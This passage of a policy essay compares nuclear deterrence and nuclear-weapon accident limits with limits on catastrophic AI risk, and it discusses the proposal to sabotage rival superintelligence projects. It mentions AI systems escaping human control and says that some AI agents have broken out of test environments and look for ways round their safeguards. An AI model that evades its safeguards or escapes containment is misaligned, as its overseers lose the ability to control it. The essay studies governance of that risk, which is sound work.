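McNamara's 20–25% was the minimum damage to inflict on an enemy, and he considered exceeding it a waste of money, whereas an AI risk limit is a maximum on the danger that a developer imposes on the public. Damage limitation is a better match. McNamara estimated that a Soviet attack on military and urban targets in 1976 would kill 22–45% of Americans even with the program he had already approved. By deciding against further defenses, he accepted that level of harm if war came, but he set no limit on the probability of war.

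A deeper difference is that the risk can serve a purpose in deterrence. In Schelling's theory, removing the danger also removes the threat, so a country may want to keep some of it. Schelling allows that the risk of accidental war may be a by-product, for example when both sides put their forces on alert to protect themselves, but even then the danger can help to deter an opponent. AI developers gain nothing from the danger itself and would willingly sell an equally capable model that carried no risk. They have no such reason to keep a risk that they could easily remove, so ALARP suits AI better than it suits deterrence.

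The comparison is less clear-cut on who has the authority to accept the risk. McNamara reported to an elected president and presented the criterion to Congress, while the leaders of AI companies answer mainly to boards and shareholders. Homeland Security News Wire calls private development one of the obvious differences between AI and the bomb. But elections gave nuclear planners only limited authority, because the war plan was secret and people in other countries had no vote. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962), a Soviet first strike on military and urban targets would lead to a war that killed 75 million Americans and 115 million West Europeans. The nuclear example therefore supports giving governments more authority over AI, but it doesn't show that one government can accept a global risk on everyone's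 behalf.

Nuclear planners could also count weapons, though with difficulty. McNamara listed 934 American intercontinental missile launchers in 1966 and between 310 and 364 Soviet ones. He expected 600–700 Soviet launchers in the 1968 budget year, up from an earlier estimate of 514–582, and warned that some new Soviet technology might stay hidden until about three years before deployment.

The physics of a single explosion was well known from tests, but the effects of a nuclear war were not. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* describes simulations of thousands of explosions as "suspect" because analysts had to extrapolate from single ones. Nobody knew how survivors would behave or whether they could find enough food. In the early 1980s, scientists also calculated that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate, an effect the 1960s damage estimates had left out.

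This uncertainty about the effects of war makes nuclear risk more like AI risk, but nuclear planners can still measure more. Engineers could test a bomb in a desert and measure the result, but nobody can safely test an AI catastrophe. Data centers and chips can be counted, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, an AI Frontiers article (2025), warns that better algorithms or training methods can matter just as much. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised US policymakers in January 2025 because its developer had needed much less computing infrastructure than they expected. The National Institute for Public Policy similarly argues that AI doesn't fit arms control based on counting and capping weapons.

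Nuclear forces also changed, though more slowly than AI models do. McNamara expected the Soviet missile force to be about two to three times its 1966 size by 1971. He kept his criterion fixed, tested US forces against threats worse than he expected, and worked out how early he would have to order extra weapons. AI developers could use the same approach. A limit on catastrophic harm doesn't go out of date when a new model arrives, and a developer can prepare safeguards for a more capable model than it expects. But it may have only months to prepare, while McNamara planned five years ahead.

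The last difference concerns competition. Two countries that can destroy each other even after being attacked gain little by striking first, but an AI company that moves faster can win customers, and its rivals have no comparable way to retaliate. Mutual vulnerability did not prevent an arms race, however, and the US stockpile grew to about 31,000 warheads by 1967. Fear can also make each side more likely to attack. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) uses game theory to examine how each player's fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial chance of war.

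AI developers share one vulnerability, because a model that escapes human control could harm the winner of the race as much as the loser. But this danger restrains developers only if they believe in it and expect their rivals to slow down too. Nuclear deterrence required less trust, because each side could retaliate regardless of what the other believed or promised.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

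In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to give AI competitors a similar reason for restraint. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival might become militarily unbeatable if it controlled the system and could endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, and the threat could discourage anyone from starting one.

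Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), is the most developed attempt to apply nuclear deterrence to AI, and it addresses the lack of mutual restraint. Under MAIM, states would agree on an escalation ladder, which might start with covert interference in a training run and end with physical attacks on data centers. They would also clarify which projects they consider unacceptable and let each other verify what their data centers are doing.

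*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat is practical because data centers are huge, hot and hard to hide underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. It proposes focusing on preventing an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. A state could then continue with slower, more supervised development.

Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the proposed sabotage would come before a rival had finished its project. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference and compare sabotage to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. The popular version in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is less careful, saying that dangerous projects should "provoke retaliation".

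#### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticise the proposal. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they object that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it might as well try to finish. A simple model shows when this objection works. Suppose superintelligence would be worth G to the state, slower development would be worth B, and sabotage would impose an extra cost C beyond the loss of the project. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worthwhile only if

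(1 − s) × G − s × C > B

The table shows how likely sabotage must be to make racing no better than the alternative, if G is 10.

| Value of slower development (B) | No extra cost (C = 0) | Large extra cost (C = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 | 40% | 20% |

The objection is right in the top-left case, where a state has nothing to lose by trying. It is much weaker if the state can keep developing valuable AI by safer methods, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie sabotage to particular dangerous activities. Their reply therefore depends on whether states can tell dangerous development from safe development.

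AI Frontiers doubts that intelligence agencies can reliably identify secret attempts to build superintelligence. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 large AI projects are such attempts, and agencies correctly identify 90% of them but also flag 10% of the harmless projects. They would flag 18 dangerous projects and 98 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. A state that acted on every alarm could start a conflict over an ordinary cloud computing service.

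Waiting for more evidence would reduce false alarms, but a project might succeed in the meantime. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give states months or years between the start of automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line, since US generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without specifying the threshold. This is a fair answer to the demand for a precise threshold, but a state that makes a vague threat still needs to know roughly what its rival is doing.

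#### Would it make war more likely?

The two sides of this debate disagree most about stability. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD because it relies on striking first, whereas MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by doing so. He also thinks that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons, and that a state could become immune to sabotage by finishing early.

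Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. Developers need strong security to stop criminals from stealing model weights, so a safeguard against misuse could weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, but it is unclear how a company could keep thieves out while leaving a rival government able to get in.

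Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed escalation steps would at least make them more predictable. They also object that Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM too closely with MAD, arguing that sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can prove who was responsible. They are right, but a victim that can't identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country.

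The case for sabotage also depends on whether superintelligence would make one state unbeatable. Lawfare argues that if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. States would then have much less reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data centers. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, and would rely on better intelligence, stronger infrastructure and mutual promises not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise favors resilience over restricting the pace of AI.

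MAIM may still be useful as a warning about how governments could behave. To justify it as a way of managing risk, its supporters would have to show that the threat of sabotage reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of an equally deadly war. If it reduced the first by two percentage points but raised the second by three, it would make people less safe. Nobody seems to have published an estimate comparing the two effects.

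### Limits on weapon accidents

The closest nuclear precedent for an AI risk limit comes from weapon safety. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set maximum probabilities for an accidental nuclear explosion. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* still lists them.

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
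|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion per weapon over its lifetime |
| An accident such as a fire or plane crash | 1 in a million per weapon and accident |
| The conventional explosive inside the bomb goes off at one point | 1 in a million |

In the last row, a nuclear explosion means a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. The limits specify a harm, a likelihood and a unit, as an AI risk limit should. They restrict the risk of accidental explosion, which the military accepts as an unwanted by-product of having nuclear weapons.

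In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer, Parker Jones, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

Engineers could not run the billion crash tests needed to check the limits on the probability of accidental detonation, so they relied on design. A modern weapon has two "strong links", which block the firing signal unless they receive a specific code or motion. If each fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 accidents, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in a million. The weapon also has a "weak link", a component it needs to explode, which stops working in a fire before the strong links do.

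These limits also show that a regulator can set a number before engineers know how to meet it. The first bomb with the full modern set of safety devices entered production only in the late 1970s. It may be better for AI regulators to set a limit before they have reliable estimates, because a limit can give engineers a reason to invent better safeguards. But the military kept many older weapons without the new devices for years, so an AI limit would need a deadline for existing models to comply.

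The precedent covers only part of AI risk. Walske's criteria apply to a weapon that explodes without receiving the signals to do so. They exclude deliberate use and a president's decision to launch missiles because of a false alarm. An equivalent AI limit would cover a model that causes a catastrophe by itself, but not one that a terrorist uses as a weapon. AI agents, unlike bombs, can also look for ways around their safeguards, and some have already broken out of test environments. Developers should therefore copy the approach of setting a limit and building independent safeguards that fail safely, but they shouldn't assume that they can achieve a probability of one in a billion.

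### The yearly risk of nuclear war

Walske's limits have no counterpart for nuclear war as a whole, though researchers have since tried to estimate that risk. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, considered crises like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and assumed that one in three would lead to one. He then gave a 10–50% chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this would lead to full-scale war. The yearly risk is therefore between

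0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

and

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

or between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200. Over 60 years, these figures would mean a total risk of about 1% or 26%.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler studied a different route to nuclear war in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In their model, an early-warning system raises a false alarm, officials fail to dismiss it, and a leader launches missiles in response. Their ranges for the annual probability of such a war had upper ends of several percent and lower ends at least hundreds of times lower.

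Both estimates depend heavily on judgement, and even people who lived through the same crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between 1 in 3 and even, and Bundy later put it at up to 1 in 100. The studies still identify which facts matter most, such as how often false alarms happen and how leaders respond to them. A government could use that information to reduce the danger even if it didn't trust the final percentage.

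The low end of Hellman's range equals the invented developer's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, but that limit covers events that kill more than 50 people, while a full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions. If HSE's criterion is extended with a slope of −1, the limit for an event that kills 100 million people is 1 in 10 billion a year, and by that standard the risk of nuclear war has been intolerable for decades.

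Living with the risk of nuclear war doesn't mean accepting it, and Hellman published his estimate to argue that the risk was far too high. The estimate therefore doesn't justify allowing AI developers a similar risk. Using nuclear war as a baseline would also repeat the mistake of judging AI only by marginal risk. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 in 200, an AI project with a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing as many people would raise the total risk by only about 4%, but would be 2 million times the extended HSE limit.
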